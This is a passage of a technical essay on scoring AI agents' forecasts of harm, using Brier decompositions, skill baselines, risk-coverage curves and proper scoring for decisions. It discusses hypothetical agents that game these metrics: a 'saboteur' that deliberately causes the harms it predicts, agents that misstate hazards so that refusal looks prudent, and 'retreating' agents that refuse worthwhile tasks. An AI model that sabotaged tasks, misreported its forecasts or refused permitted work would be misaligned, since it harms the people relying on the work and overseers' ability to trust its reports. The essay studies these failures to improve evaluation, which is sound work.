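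### Manufactured resolution

The coin-tosser causes none of its harms on purpose, but the saboteur chooses 500 tasks, predicts harm on them and then causes it. This gives the saboteur a resolution of 0.25, the highest any agent can have. Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, and uncertainty reaches 0.25 only when harm follows exactly half the time, so no agent can reach 0.25 at any other rate of harm. A developer who rewarded resolution would therefore give the highest reward to an agent that behaves like the saboteur.

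An uninformed agent can look knowledgeable with much less sabotage. If the uninformed attempter wrecks a share s of its tasks, forecasting 1 on those and 0.3 on the others, it remains perfectly calibrated and its resolution is 0.49s(1 − s). When it wrecks one task in ten, its resolution is 0.044, slightly more than the informed attempter achieves with real knowledge of the hazards. Even the first wrecked task raises resolution, so training could lead an agent into sabotage through small steps that each increase the reward.

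Dividing resolution by uncertainty lets an agent inflate its score with fewer deliberate harms when harms are rare. If the refuser deliberately wrecks 10 of its 1,000 tasks and forecasts harm with probability 1 on each of them, its ratio of resolution to uncertainty rises from 0 to 0.50, compared with 0.19 for the informed attempter. Its AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Counting harms doesn't reveal the manipulation, because the refuser causes about 20 in total and the informed attempter causes 300.

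The individual forecasts do reveal this. An agent that states a probability of 1 for harm and then goes ahead, with a safe action available, has knowingly chosen the harm. An evaluator who uses resolution as a diagnostic can look for such cases. An agent has little reason to produce them unless a developer trains it with resolution as a reward.

### Rare harms and small samples

The calculations so far use expected frequencies, but an evaluator observes only actual counts. An agent that retreats causes few harms, so its ratio of resolution to uncertainty is unreliable in real data, even though the ratio is most interesting for such agents. The refuser's expected number of harms in 1,000 tasks is 10, but in about 19 runs out of 20 the actual number will be between 4 and 16, so luck alone can change the ratio's denominator fourfold. In a run of only 100 tasks, the refuser has a 37% chance of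 causing no harm, which makes the uncertainty term zero and the ratio undefined.

The numerator is just as fragile. Suppose the refuser forecasts 0.01 on 999 tasks and 0.02 on one, which happens to be among its ten harms. That task forms its own group with a harm rate of 100%, which raises the ratio from 0 to 0.10. The same luck would raise the ratio for the uninformed attempter, which has 300 harms, to only 0.002. AUROC is also less reliable with few harms. If an agent's forecasts vary but carry no information, the standard error of its AUROC over 1,000 tasks is about 0.02 with 300 harms and 0.09 with 10.

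Estimated resolution also has a bias, which usually runs upwards. If an evaluator sorts uninformative forecasts into K groups, chance gives the groups somewhat different harm frequencies. Resolution squares those differences, so they can't cancel out. The expected estimate is

(K − 1) f(1 − f)/N,

where f is the true base rate and N the number of tasks. Dividing by uncertainty leaves roughly (K − 1)/N. With ten groups, that is 0.009 for 1,000 tasks, which does little damage. For 100 tasks it is 0.09, more than twice the selective agent's true value of 0.039. At the extreme, an agent that never states the same number twice puts every task in a group of its own. Each group's harm frequency is then 0 or 1, and estimated resolution equals uncertainty, as though the agent had perfect foresight. The reliability term rises to match, so the Brier score itself stays correct. *Estimating reliability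 and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the uncorrected terms make the score attainable by recalibration look better than it is.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, propose a correction. It subtracts an estimate of the luck within each group, and then adds back a small term because the overall base rate is itself an estimate:

corrected resolution = resolution − Σ (n_k/N) f_k(1 − f_k)/(n_k − 1) + f(1 − f)/(N − 1).

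n_k is the number of tasks in group k, f_k is the observed harm frequency in that group, and f is now the observed base rate. The sum leaves out groups with only one task, because the luck within a group can't be estimated from a single outcome. Ferro and Fricker show that no decomposition can be completely unbiased. They also note that resolution can be underestimated. In the formula, this happens when forecasts are nearly as sharp as the saboteur's, because the groups then contain almost no luck to subtract and the last term is larger than the amount subtracted.

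Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on artificial data with the same base rate as our two attempters, 0.3. Each of the 100 trials had 250 forecasts, which took six different values, and the true resolution was 0.029. On average, the usual estimate was too high by 0.0032, or about 11%, and the corrected estimate was too low by 0.0003. Both estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.0085 across trials, so chance affected the result of any one trial more than bias did. The corrected estimate can also fall below zero, although true resolution cannot. Siegert suggests shrinking the correction just enough to keep every term within its possible range.

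Even a long record leaves some uncertainty in the estimated resolution. Siegert also scored more than 3,000 daily forecasts of unusually warm days in Dresden, made over ten years, and two standard deviations still came to about 13% either side of the estimate. That calculation treats the days as independent, but an agent's successive actions on one job may be much less so.

Yaniv, Yates and Smith (1991), in *Measures of discrimination skill in probabilistic judgment*, built an unbiased measure on Murphy's resolution. The measure can also be read as a percentage of variance explained, and they found that it is related to Pearson's chi-square statistic. An evaluator can use this relation to estimate roughly how many tasks are needed to detect resolution. Multiplying the observed ratio of resolution to uncertainty by the number of tasks gives the chi-square statistic for a table of forecast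 groups against outcomes. With two groups and a 5% significance test, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting real resolution when the number of tasks times the true ratio is about 7.85. This requires about 40 tasks for the informed attempter and 200 for the selective agent. Sorting forecasts into ten groups roughly doubles both numbers of tasks.

A refuser might instead know that half of its safe actions carry a hazard of 0.015 and half carry 0.005. If it states those numbers, its ratio is 0.0025. Detecting that takes about 3,100 tasks, in which the agent would cause about 31 harms. When harm is rare, the number of harms matters much more than the number of tasks, so a thousand safe actions are too few to show that an agent can't rank them by risk.

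### Risk–coverage curves

None of the measures so far records how much the agent attempted. Researchers who study selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, report this by plotting risk (the error rate among answers given) against coverage (the share of questions answered). In the running example, risk is the harm rate among attempts.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a report needs both coverage, the share of questions answered, and accuracy on those questions. In its example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a second answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it also gives right answers to only 4.95%, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better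 at choosing which questions to answer. The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it kept only its most confident answers, and even withholding answers at random, as the coin-tosser does, would reduce the number of wrong ones. The paper therefore compares models at the same coverage.

Comparing agents at the same coverage corrects a comparison that resolution got wrong. If an overseer allows the informed attempter to act only when it forecasts a risk of 0.1, the agent's coverage falls to 0.5 and its harm rate among attempts falls to 0.1. The selective agent has the same coverage and harm rate, as it should, because both agents have the same information. The coin-tosser also has coverage of 0.5, but its harm rate is 0.3. The refuser has zero coverage, which clearly distinguishes it from the uninformed attempter.

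Coverage also helps to show whether errors fell because the agent declined more or because it did better. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an agent system for research groups whose error rate on attempted answers was 0.104, against 0.518 for the bare model, while coverage fell from 0.844 to 0.628. Correct answers rose from 41% to 56% of all questions, so declining more does not fully explain the fall in errors. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects in models trained to abstain. About 84% of abstentions by one of these models, TruthRL, were on questions that the starting model had answered wrongly. Adding a strong confidence estimate to the untrained model worked equally well for choosing when to abstain, so TruthRL's advantage came from answering better. They also found that TruthRL's coverage hardly changed when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. A model trained this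 way therefore gives an evaluator only one point on the curve that varying a confidence threshold would trace.

Summarising a curve by the area beneath it brings back some of the earlier problem, because the saboteur scores better than the informed attempter. Lower areas are better, and if tied tasks enter in random order, the area is 0.153 for the saboteur and 0.161 for the informed attempter. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this area gives too much weight to failures among the most confident predictions. The saboteur has no such failures, because its forecasts of 0 always come true. The paper proposes dividing the failures by all cases instead of only the accepted ones. The areas then become 0.100 for the informed attempter, 0.125 for the saboteur and 0.150 for the uninformed attempter. The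 same change substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of the six datasets tested in the paper.

All of this work assumes that declining to answer does not change the hidden outcome. A photograph shows a cat or a dog whether or not the classifier answers, so an evaluator who has the label can check whether a withheld answer would have been right. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) looks up how a baseline model answered each question that the cautious system declined, and counts the abstention as "lost value" if the baseline was right. One version of the system declined 12.3% of questions and cut the rate of wrong answers by about a third.

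When an agent declines an action, there may be no outcome to check. If it never sends a payment, nobody learns whether the payment would have gone to the wrong account. Declining can also cause harm, which the harm rate among attempts omits. Five of the selective agent's 55 harms come from safe actions, as do all ten of the refuser's, which the curve cannot show.

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats abstentions as missing data and estimates how a classifier would have scored "had it not been allowed to abstain". The estimate requires that the evaluation data be independent of the training data and that every input have some chance of receiving an answer. If a classifier always abstains on certain inputs, its hidden answers there could be arbitrarily bad and no amount of data would reveal it. The refuser breaks the second condition on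 every task, and the selective agent breaks it on the high-hazard half.

Those missing outcomes would distinguish retreat from prudent avoidance. Choe and colleagues describe an earlier measure, by Condessa and colleagues, that gives a classifier credit for withholding answers that would have been wrong. In the example, half of the tasks that the selective agent declined would have ended in harm, compared with only a tenth of the low-hazard tasks that the refuser declined. An evaluator could measure this difference directly by having the agents attempt those tasks, perhaps in a copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm.

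### Cost-weighted scores

An overseer who fears harm more than delay might try to fix the scoring by using a strictly proper score that gives worse mistakes more weight. Suppose the overseer blocks any action whose forecast exceeds a threshold c, losing 1 − c by allowing a harmful action and c by blocking a harmless one. A cost-weighted score adds up these losses over all thresholds, with more weight on the thresholds that matter most. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. Raghu and colleagues use a family of cost-weighted scores, which they sum over the steps of a whole trajectory.

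An honest agent's expected loss is still concave in p, as with every strictly proper score, so reweighting can't remove the preference for predictable outcomes. For a single threshold c, the expected loss is the smaller of (1 − c)p and c(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p equals c. The weights therefore only affect where the expected loss peaks, and the refuser keeps its advantage. Siegert shows that the same split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty works for any score, and the refuser's resolution is still zero.

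One member of the family that Raghu and colleagues use for forecasts of success gives threshold c a weight proportional to c(1 − c)³. It looks well suited to forecasts of harm in the running example, because the weight peaks at 0.25, close to the hazard of 0.26 at which an attempt stops being worthwhile. Scaled to the same maximum as the Brier score, it gives an honest agent an expected loss of 0.104 for a low-hazard attempt and 0.011 for the safe action. This gap is wider than under the Brier score, so the agent abandons low-hazard tasks when the score's weight reaches about 6.9 instead of 8. An action with a 99% chance of harm has an expected loss of 0.005, about half that of the safe action, so a score designed to emphasise harm would, on its own, favour an agent that causes it.

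## Which baseline the agent's forecasts should be compared with

In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were right. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, traces many of today's methods of judging forecasts to the argument that followed.

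Finley had forecast 100 tornadoes, and 28 of them occurred. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 forecasts made at random would include about 1.8 hits on average. To give no credit for the hits expected by chance, Gilbert subtracted 1.8 from the 28 hits and from the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred. Dividing the first result by the second gives 0.22 for Finley and 0 for someone who never forecasts a tornado. In 1889 another critic, Clayton, objected that Gilbert should have taken the tornado frequency from an earlier period, not from the same months as the forecasts.

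Finley could not choose the weather, and Gilbert and Clayton did not have to account for forecasters who influence the outcomes they predict. Hogan, a meteorologist at the University of Reading, states the usual assumption that a given set of weather conditions has a fixed base rate. For an agent, the base rate on a given set of tasks depends on the actions it chooses. On the same 1,000 tasks, the base rate is 0.3 for the two attempters and 0.01 for the refuser.

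### Skill of the five agents under four baselines

An evaluator could compare the agents in the running example with any of these baselines:

- **Own base rate:** the share of the agent's own tasks that ended in harm, which is Gilbert's choice.
- **Outside rate:** a constant 0.3, the harm rate when earlier agents attempted every task, which is closer to what Clayton wanted.
- **Task hazard:** 0.1 on low-hazard tasks and 0.5 on high-hazard tasks, the rates under a reference policy that attempts everything.
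- **Action's base rate:** the forecast of an observer who sees which action the agent took, but not the task, and states how often that action ends in harm.

The evaluator scores each baseline forecast on the outcomes of the agent's own actions. The table gives the resulting skill.

| Agent | Own base rate | Outside rate | Task hazard | Action's base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed attempter | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
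| Uninformed attempter | 0 | 0 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Selective agent | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Refuser | 0 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Saboteur | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Using the outside rate as the baseline rewards an agent for refusing the work, because the baseline is a forecast of what would happen if the agent did the work, which it never intended to do. On the refuser's outcomes, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.01 × 0.49 + 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.094. The refuser's own score is 0.0099, so its skill is 1 − 0.0099/0.094, or 0.89.

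Using better information about the tasks makes this worse. The task-hazard baseline predicts a 0.5 probability of harm on the high-hazard half, where the refuser almost never causes harm. It scores 0.134 on the refuser's outcomes, which raises the refuser's skill to 0.93. The informed attempter gets no credit against the same baseline, because the baseline already contains everything that agent knows.

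Comparing an agent's forecasts with the action's base rate removes the credit for choosing a predictable action. An observer who sees the refuser take the safe action forecasts 0.01, just as the refuser does. An observer who sees what the saboteur does forecasts 1 when it wrecks a task and 0 when it leaves the task alone. The observer and the saboteur then both have a Brier score of 0, so the skill formula gives 0/0. The table shows 0 because the saboteur adds nothing to what the observer knows. The formula is defined for the refuser that wrecks 10 of its 1,000 tasks, whose skill is 0.50 against its own base rate and exactly 0 against the action's.

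This baseline depends on how the evaluator describes the actions. If the log records deliberate damage as another attempt, the observer states 0.5 every time and the saboteur's skill returns to 1. If the log is so detailed that it distinguishes commands run on a live database from those run on a test copy, the observer may be able to work out the hazard from the action alone, and the informed attempter's skill disappears. The description should cover what the agent did and leave out, as far as possible, what it had to know about the task. Evaluators will sometimes disagree about which details to include.

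The informed attempter's score of 0.19 is the highest possible for an agent that knows only which half a task belongs to, even though it may look low. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) notes that any forecaster's skill score is limited by the best forecast the available information allows.

### Skill that comes from pooling

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather, so a forecaster can do no better than state how often an event usually happens on each island. The event is a temperature above zero. Temperatures average α on one island and −α on the other, both with a standard deviation of 1. If an evaluator pools the islands, the reported skill is zero when α is zero and rises towards 1 as α grows, even though the forecasts still give only each island's usual frequency. When α is 1, the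 event happens on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. Forecasting those two frequencies gives a Brier score of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for the pooled base rate of 0.5, so the skill is 0.47.

An agent's attempts and safe actions can differ in the same way as the islands. The coin-tosser, which picks the tasks it attempts at random, has no skill on either its attempts or its safe actions, but its skill is 0.16 if an evaluator pools the two and uses its overall base rate as the baseline.

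Unlike an islander, an agent can also choose which cases go into each group. Suppose an agent knows the hazards and does the opposite of the selective agent, attempting the high-hazard half and declining the rest. It forecasts 0.5 for the cases it attempts and 0.01 for those it declines. Because these forecasts are far apart, its skill against its own base rate is 0.32. This is higher than the informed attempter's 0.19 because the agent attempts the wrong half of the cases. Its skill against the action's base rate is zero.

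Hamill and Juras recommend calculating skill separately for groups with similar base rates, partly because pooling also weights the groups unevenly. In their second example, forecasts are worthless on one island and very good on the other, where the event is about eleven times as common. The equitable threat score, a modern name for Gilbert's ratio, is about 0 for the first island and 0.53 for the second. The pooled score is 0.50 because nearly all the hits come from the second island.

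The same thing happens when an agent knows the hazards but tosses a coin to decide what to attempt. Its skill over the action's base rate is 0.19 on attempts and 0 on safe actions, and the pooled figure is 0.18. Hamill and Juras suggest averaging the groups' skills when a single number is required, which here gives about 0.10. But that average falls whenever the agent declines more tasks, even when declining is sensible, so reporting the two groups' skills separately is better.

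The effect is large in real data too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US rainfall forecasts and got a score of 0.415 when they pooled the whole country. When they sorted places into six groups by how often it rained and averaged the groups' scores, they got about 0.28. They advise checking that a measure gives zero to a forecast with no skill before trusting it. An evaluator of agents can do this by scoring the refuser and the coin-tosser first, and the outside rate fails this check.

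### When misreporting improves a skill score

Gneiting and Raftery's warning that skill scores are generally not proper applies when the baseline is the agent's own base rate. That baseline's score depends on how many harms occur. In a run with few harms, the baseline's error is small, so dividing by it magnifies the agent's errors. The agent can therefore raise its expected skill by shifting its forecasts towards what would be right in those runs.

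Suppose ten tasks each have a hazard of 0.3 and the agent must give the same forecast for all of them. Skill is undefined when every outcome is the same. If those runs are left out, the agent's expected skill is highest when it forecasts about 0.27 rather than 0.3. With 100 tasks, the best forecast is about 0.296, so the incentive to misreport is nearly gone. Murphy also put the point where this happens at about 100 forecasts. Calculating skill one forecast at a time can encourage much more misreporting.

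Rare harms need longer records, because even over 1,000 tasks the refuser would maximise its expected skill by stating about 0.009 instead of 0.01. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) gives a more serious case, in which evaluators rank forecasts by how far they beat a reference model on a betting-style score. It shows that with a reference forecast of 0.004, the ranking can favour someone who says an earthquake is impossible over someone whose forecast is perfect.

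Impropriety hardly matters to an evaluator who only measures a finished agent over thousands of tasks. It matters more to developers who use skill as a training reward, especially if they calculate it in small batches. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the Brier skill score remains proper if the baseline's score is a constant taken from other data, which would be 0.21 in the running example. The skill score is then a rescaled Brier score, and the refuser gets 0.95. This change gives the agent a reason to be honest, but it also restores the full reward for retreat.

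Meteorologists have also looked for "equitable" scores, which give all constant forecasts the same expected score. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a broad class of scores cannot be both proper and equitable. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, construct scores that are both by dropping a smoothness assumption, although these scores are not strictly proper. The simplest version counts misses and false alarms at a single threshold equal to the base rate f, which gives every constant forecast an expected loss of f(1 − f). That is 0.21 for an agent that attempts everything and 0.0099 for the refuser, the same as under the Brier score. The gap remains because equitability equalizes constant forecasts only for a given base rate, and the refuser's choice of actions changes the base rate.

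### Net value and value lost

The uninformed attempter, the selective agent and the refuser all have zero skill over the action's base rate. But the uninformed attempter causes 300 harms, the selective agent does the most useful work of all five agents, and the refuser does nothing. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at the value of their choices.

Nichols made a similar argument in 1890, during the dispute that Finley started. To find the value of the government's rain forecasts, Nichols used a way of deciding as the baseline instead of a forecast. Nichols compared what people gained by acting on the government's forecasts with what they would have gained by relying on "popular information" such as experience and weather signs.

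For an agent, that baseline is a reference policy. The one used here attempts a task when the hazard is below 0.26 and otherwise takes the safe action. Value lost is the reference policy's net value minus the agent's on the same tasks. In the running example, where each harm reduces net value by 4, the reference policy's net value is 0.28 per task. In the table, the saboteur is assumed to complete no tasks.

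| Agent | Coverage | Net value per task | Value lost | Part lost by declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed attempter | 1 | −0.2 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Uninformed attempter | 1 | −0.2 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Selective agent | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuser | 0 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Saboteur | – | −2 | 2.28 | – |

Neither low skill nor low coverage is enough to show that an agent is retreating. The selective agent makes the best choices, yet it has almost no skill under either the own-rate or the action-rate baseline. It also declines half its tasks, but this is prudent avoidance because it loses nothing by declining them. The refuser is retreating because it declines every task and gives up 0.64 on each low-hazard one.

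The last column is needed because an agent can also lose value by attempting tasks it should have declined. All of the attempters' loss comes from this, and they lose more than the refuser does. The agent that attempts only the high-hazard half has the same coverage as the selective agent but loses 0.80 per task, 0.32 from declining and 0.48 from attempting.

To calculate the value lost when an agent declines tasks, an evaluator needs to know how those tasks would have turned out. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) uses a cruder measure that doesn't require assigning values. It counts how often an agent refuses or stops when a safe path could have advanced the task. In its analysis of 2,688 episodes, models with similarly low rates of unsafe behaviour differed substantially on this measure. Two human annotators agreed about it in 83% of cases. The count gives a trivial task the same weight as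 an important one.

The tasks must also be hard enough for a loss to appear. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the small model Qwen3-4B for safety with a method called AgentAlign cut its success on multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%, because the model learned to refuse or avoid using tools. The paper notes that AgentAlign's developers had found little loss of usefulness, but they had tested it on easier, harmless requests.

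### Who sets the values

The boundary between retreat and prudent avoidance depends on the penalty for a harm, which the evaluator has to choose. If the penalty is H, attempting a task is better than the safe action when the task's hazard is below 1/H + 0.01. The selective agent's policy is therefore the best in the table for any H between about 2 and 11. An evaluator who sets H at 4 when the true value is 8 still reaches the right verdict on all five agents, but larger errors reverse the verdict.

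| Cost of a harm | Attempters | Selective agent | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| 12 | −2.60 | −0.16 | −0.12 |

If the correct penalty for a harm is 12, the refuser is right to decline everything, and an evaluator who uses 4 would wrongly judge it to be retreating. If the correct penalty is only 1, the selective agent is retreating when it declines the high-hazard half.

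The value of the safe action also matters. Declining is worth 0 in the example because the task then goes undone. If the agent instead hands the task to a person who completes it, and the result is worth more than 0.64 after paying for that person's time, handing over is the better choice even for the low-hazard tasks.

People who benefit from the agent's work and people who would suffer the harm may want harm weighted differently against task completion. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that constraining one model, Terra, by predictions of its actions' consequences raised its safety adherence by 5.78 percentage points and cut task completion by 4.66. The constraint is worthwhile only for someone who values a point of safety adherence at more than about 0.8 points of completion. An evaluator who can't settle on a weight can report the value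 lost at several weights, along with the weight at which the verdict changes.

The evaluator can also tell the agent the values and then change them. An agent that declines out of prudence should attempt more when the stated penalty for harm falls. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* with multiple-choice questions and models from 2024. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6–42% of the time. They still refused some questions when a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing.

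Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effects of the threshold's value and the prompt's wording in 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required probability of being right from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might have concluded that the models were cautious. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the stated threshold, and which questions it answers. The result may not hold for larger models, since *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B abstained more as the instructed threshold rose.

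### What the agent knew when it declined

The refuser loses 0.32 per task only if it could have told the low-hazard tasks from the others. If it couldn't, its only options were to attempt tasks blindly, at −0.2 each, or to decline them, at −0.04 each. Declining everything was then prudent, even though half the tasks were worth doing.

An evaluator can separate ignorance from retreat by using two reference policies. The first is chosen with knowledge of the hazards, and the value lost against it is what the overseer misses out on for any reason. The second is chosen using only what the agent knows, and only value lost against this policy is evidence of retreat. The refuser that can't tell the tasks apart loses nothing against it, while the refuser that can tell them apart loses the full 0.32.

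The difficulty is finding out what the agent knows. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's stated confidence as the probability that its answer is right. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). The paper uses the stated confidence to calculate regret, the expected value lost by departing from that rule.

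An overconfident model can score well on this measure. When penalties were 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-mini had the second-lowest regret of ten models after adjusting for the size of the penalty, but the second-worst payoff. It was usually wrong, yet its average stated confidence was 0.91. At these penalties, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 0.91 to 0.99, depending on the penalty. Judged by its stated confidence, most of GPT-4.1-mini's decisions broke this rule, but only narrowly, and the regret for each was small.

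An agent that retreats could benefit from the opposite error. If it forecasts a hazard of 0.3 for the low-hazard tasks, declining them looks prudent whenever the weight on harm is above about 3.4. Since the agent never attempts these tasks, no outcome contradicts its forecast.

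## Forecasts for actions not taken: theorems on conditional forecasts, random choice and rival forecasters

An evaluator can test an agent's forecasts for tasks it declines by having one fixed reference agent attempt all 1,000 tasks. Every agent forecasts how likely each attempt is to end in harm, including on tasks it would decline itself, and the evaluator scores these forecasts against the reference agent's outcomes. Harm follows 30% of the attempts whichever agent is forecasting, so no agent can shift the baseline of 0.3 by choosing different actions.

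| Forecaster | Stated hazard of an attempt | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent that knows the hazards | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Refuser that overstates the low hazard | 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Uninformed attempter | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Refuser that always says 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 | −1.7 |

The informed attempter, the selective agent and a refuser that knows the hazards all get 0.19, because their choices no longer affect the outcomes they forecast. The refuser that forecasts 0.9 for every attempt looks perfect on the safe actions it takes, but on the common attempts its Brier score is (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.21 = 0.57, so its skill is 1 − 0.57/0.21, or about −1.7. The saboteur's forecasts of 1 and 0 have a skill of about −1.4 on these attempts if it picks its targets without regard to hazard.

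This skill helps to distinguish retreat from ignorance. A skill of 0.19 shows that an agent that refused tasks knew which ones were worth attempting, but a skill of 0 doesn't settle whether it knew, because it may be hiding its knowledge.

Using a single reference agent keeps the comparison fair, but each agent then forecasts another agent's results. If the agents made their own attempts, a clumsy agent would face higher hazards than a careful one, and a saboteur could again make its forecasts come true. The attempts also cause 300 harms. Most of the theory is therefore about how to get honest forecasts for the whole menu of actions while taking only one action per task.

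### Why a forecaster can lie about what nobody tries

Suppose an overseer attempts a task if the stated hazard is below 0.26 and otherwise takes the safe action. The overseer applies the Brier score only to the forecast for the action taken, and the forecaster cares only about this score. On a low-hazard task, an honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.09. A forecaster who states a hazard of 0.3 gets the overseer to take the safe action, where the expected loss is 0.0099. The false forecast about the attempt is never scored because the overseer doesn't attempt the task.

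Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They proved that if the forecasts fully determine the choice, no score can make honesty about every action strictly best. They settled for a weaker goal, now called quasi-strict propriety, under which a forecaster loses by misstating the probability for the action taken and gains nothing by misstating the others.

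They found a score that meets this goal when the decision maker always takes the action with the highest stated chance of a good outcome. In the version given in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011), a forecaster who states a probability g of a good outcome scores 2g − g² if it follows and −g² if it does not. Apart from a constant, this is the Brier score with a fine of 1 for every harm. An honest forecaster expects g², which rises with g, so the forecaster and the decision maker want the same action. In the running example, that is always the safe action, with an expected score of 0.98 against 0.81 for a low-hazard attempt, so the fine again favours retreat.

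The fine is essential. Hudson stresses another part of the 2010 result, that no symmetric score is even quasi-strictly proper for a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best. Symmetric scores, which include the Brier and logarithmic scores, treat all outcomes alike.

Rewarding an expert for improving on an earlier forecast creates a different reason to lie. In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but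 falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the expert earns 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. A skill score with a fixed baseline gives an adviser the same incentive to steer the client towards the option whose baseline forecast is most wrong.

An agent that chooses its own actions can get the easier score without lying. It can honestly state 0.1 for an attempt, take the safe action anyway and have the same expected loss, 0.0099, as if it had lied. The impossibility result still applies, since the agent's score doesn't depend on what it says about the actions it avoids. A false forecast becomes useful to the agent when an overseer relies on it to grant permission or judge whether a refusal was prudent.

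### Random attempts and inverse-probability weights

Chen and Kash proved that a strictly proper score exists whenever the decision maker gives every action some chance, whatever the forecasts are. Chen and colleagues proved that this condition is also necessary when several forecasters take part in a market, and almost necessary when there is only one. They also show how to construct such a score: divide any strictly proper score for the chosen action by the probability the decision maker gave that action.

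They compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who can grade only one question per exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the mark on the graded question by its chance. The expected mark is then the same as if the assistant had graded everything.

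Suppose our overseer follows the forecast 95% of the time and does the opposite in a randomly chosen 5% of cases. On a low-hazard task, the forecaster can say 0.1 or falsely say 0.3.

| Stated hazard | Overseer's usual action | Expected loss without weights | Expected loss with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (honest) | Attempt | 0.086 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 (false) | Safe action | 0.016 | 0.140 |

Random choice alone doesn't stop the forecaster from lying, because a small risk of being caught is worth taking for an outcome that is much easier to predict. Weighting each loss by the inverse of the action's probability removes this incentive. The loss on an action chosen 5% of the time is multiplied by 20, and the loss on one chosen 95% of the time by about 1.05. The probabilities then cancel out, so the forecaster's expected loss includes the full loss on each action, however often the overseer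 chooses it.

The weights also recover the common set of attempts from a record distorted by an agent's choices. If the overseer reverses 5% of the selective agent's choices, the record contains 475 low-hazard attempts and 25 high-hazard ones, with a harm rate of 0.12. After weighting, each group counts as 500 attempts and the harm rate is 0.3 again.

The drawback is that the scores are noisier. For example, if a refuser states the hazards honestly and the overseer overrides 5% of its refusals, the loss on its attempt forecast for a low-hazard task is zero in 95% of cases, 0.2 in 4.5% and 16.2 in 0.5%. The average loss is 0.09, the same as if the overseer attempted every task, but the standard deviation rises from 0.24 to 1.14. Over 1,000 tasks, the refuser's expected advantage over a constant forecast of 0.3 is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.024 instead of 0.005.

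The roughly 50 forced attempts cause about 15 harms, where the safe action would have caused 0.5. The 25 high-hazard attempts lose 24 in net value, and the 25 low-hazard attempts gain 16 because the refuser should have made those anyway. Forcing only 1% of attempts reduces the harms to 3 but raises the standard error to 0.054, which is larger than the advantage the evaluator is trying to measure.

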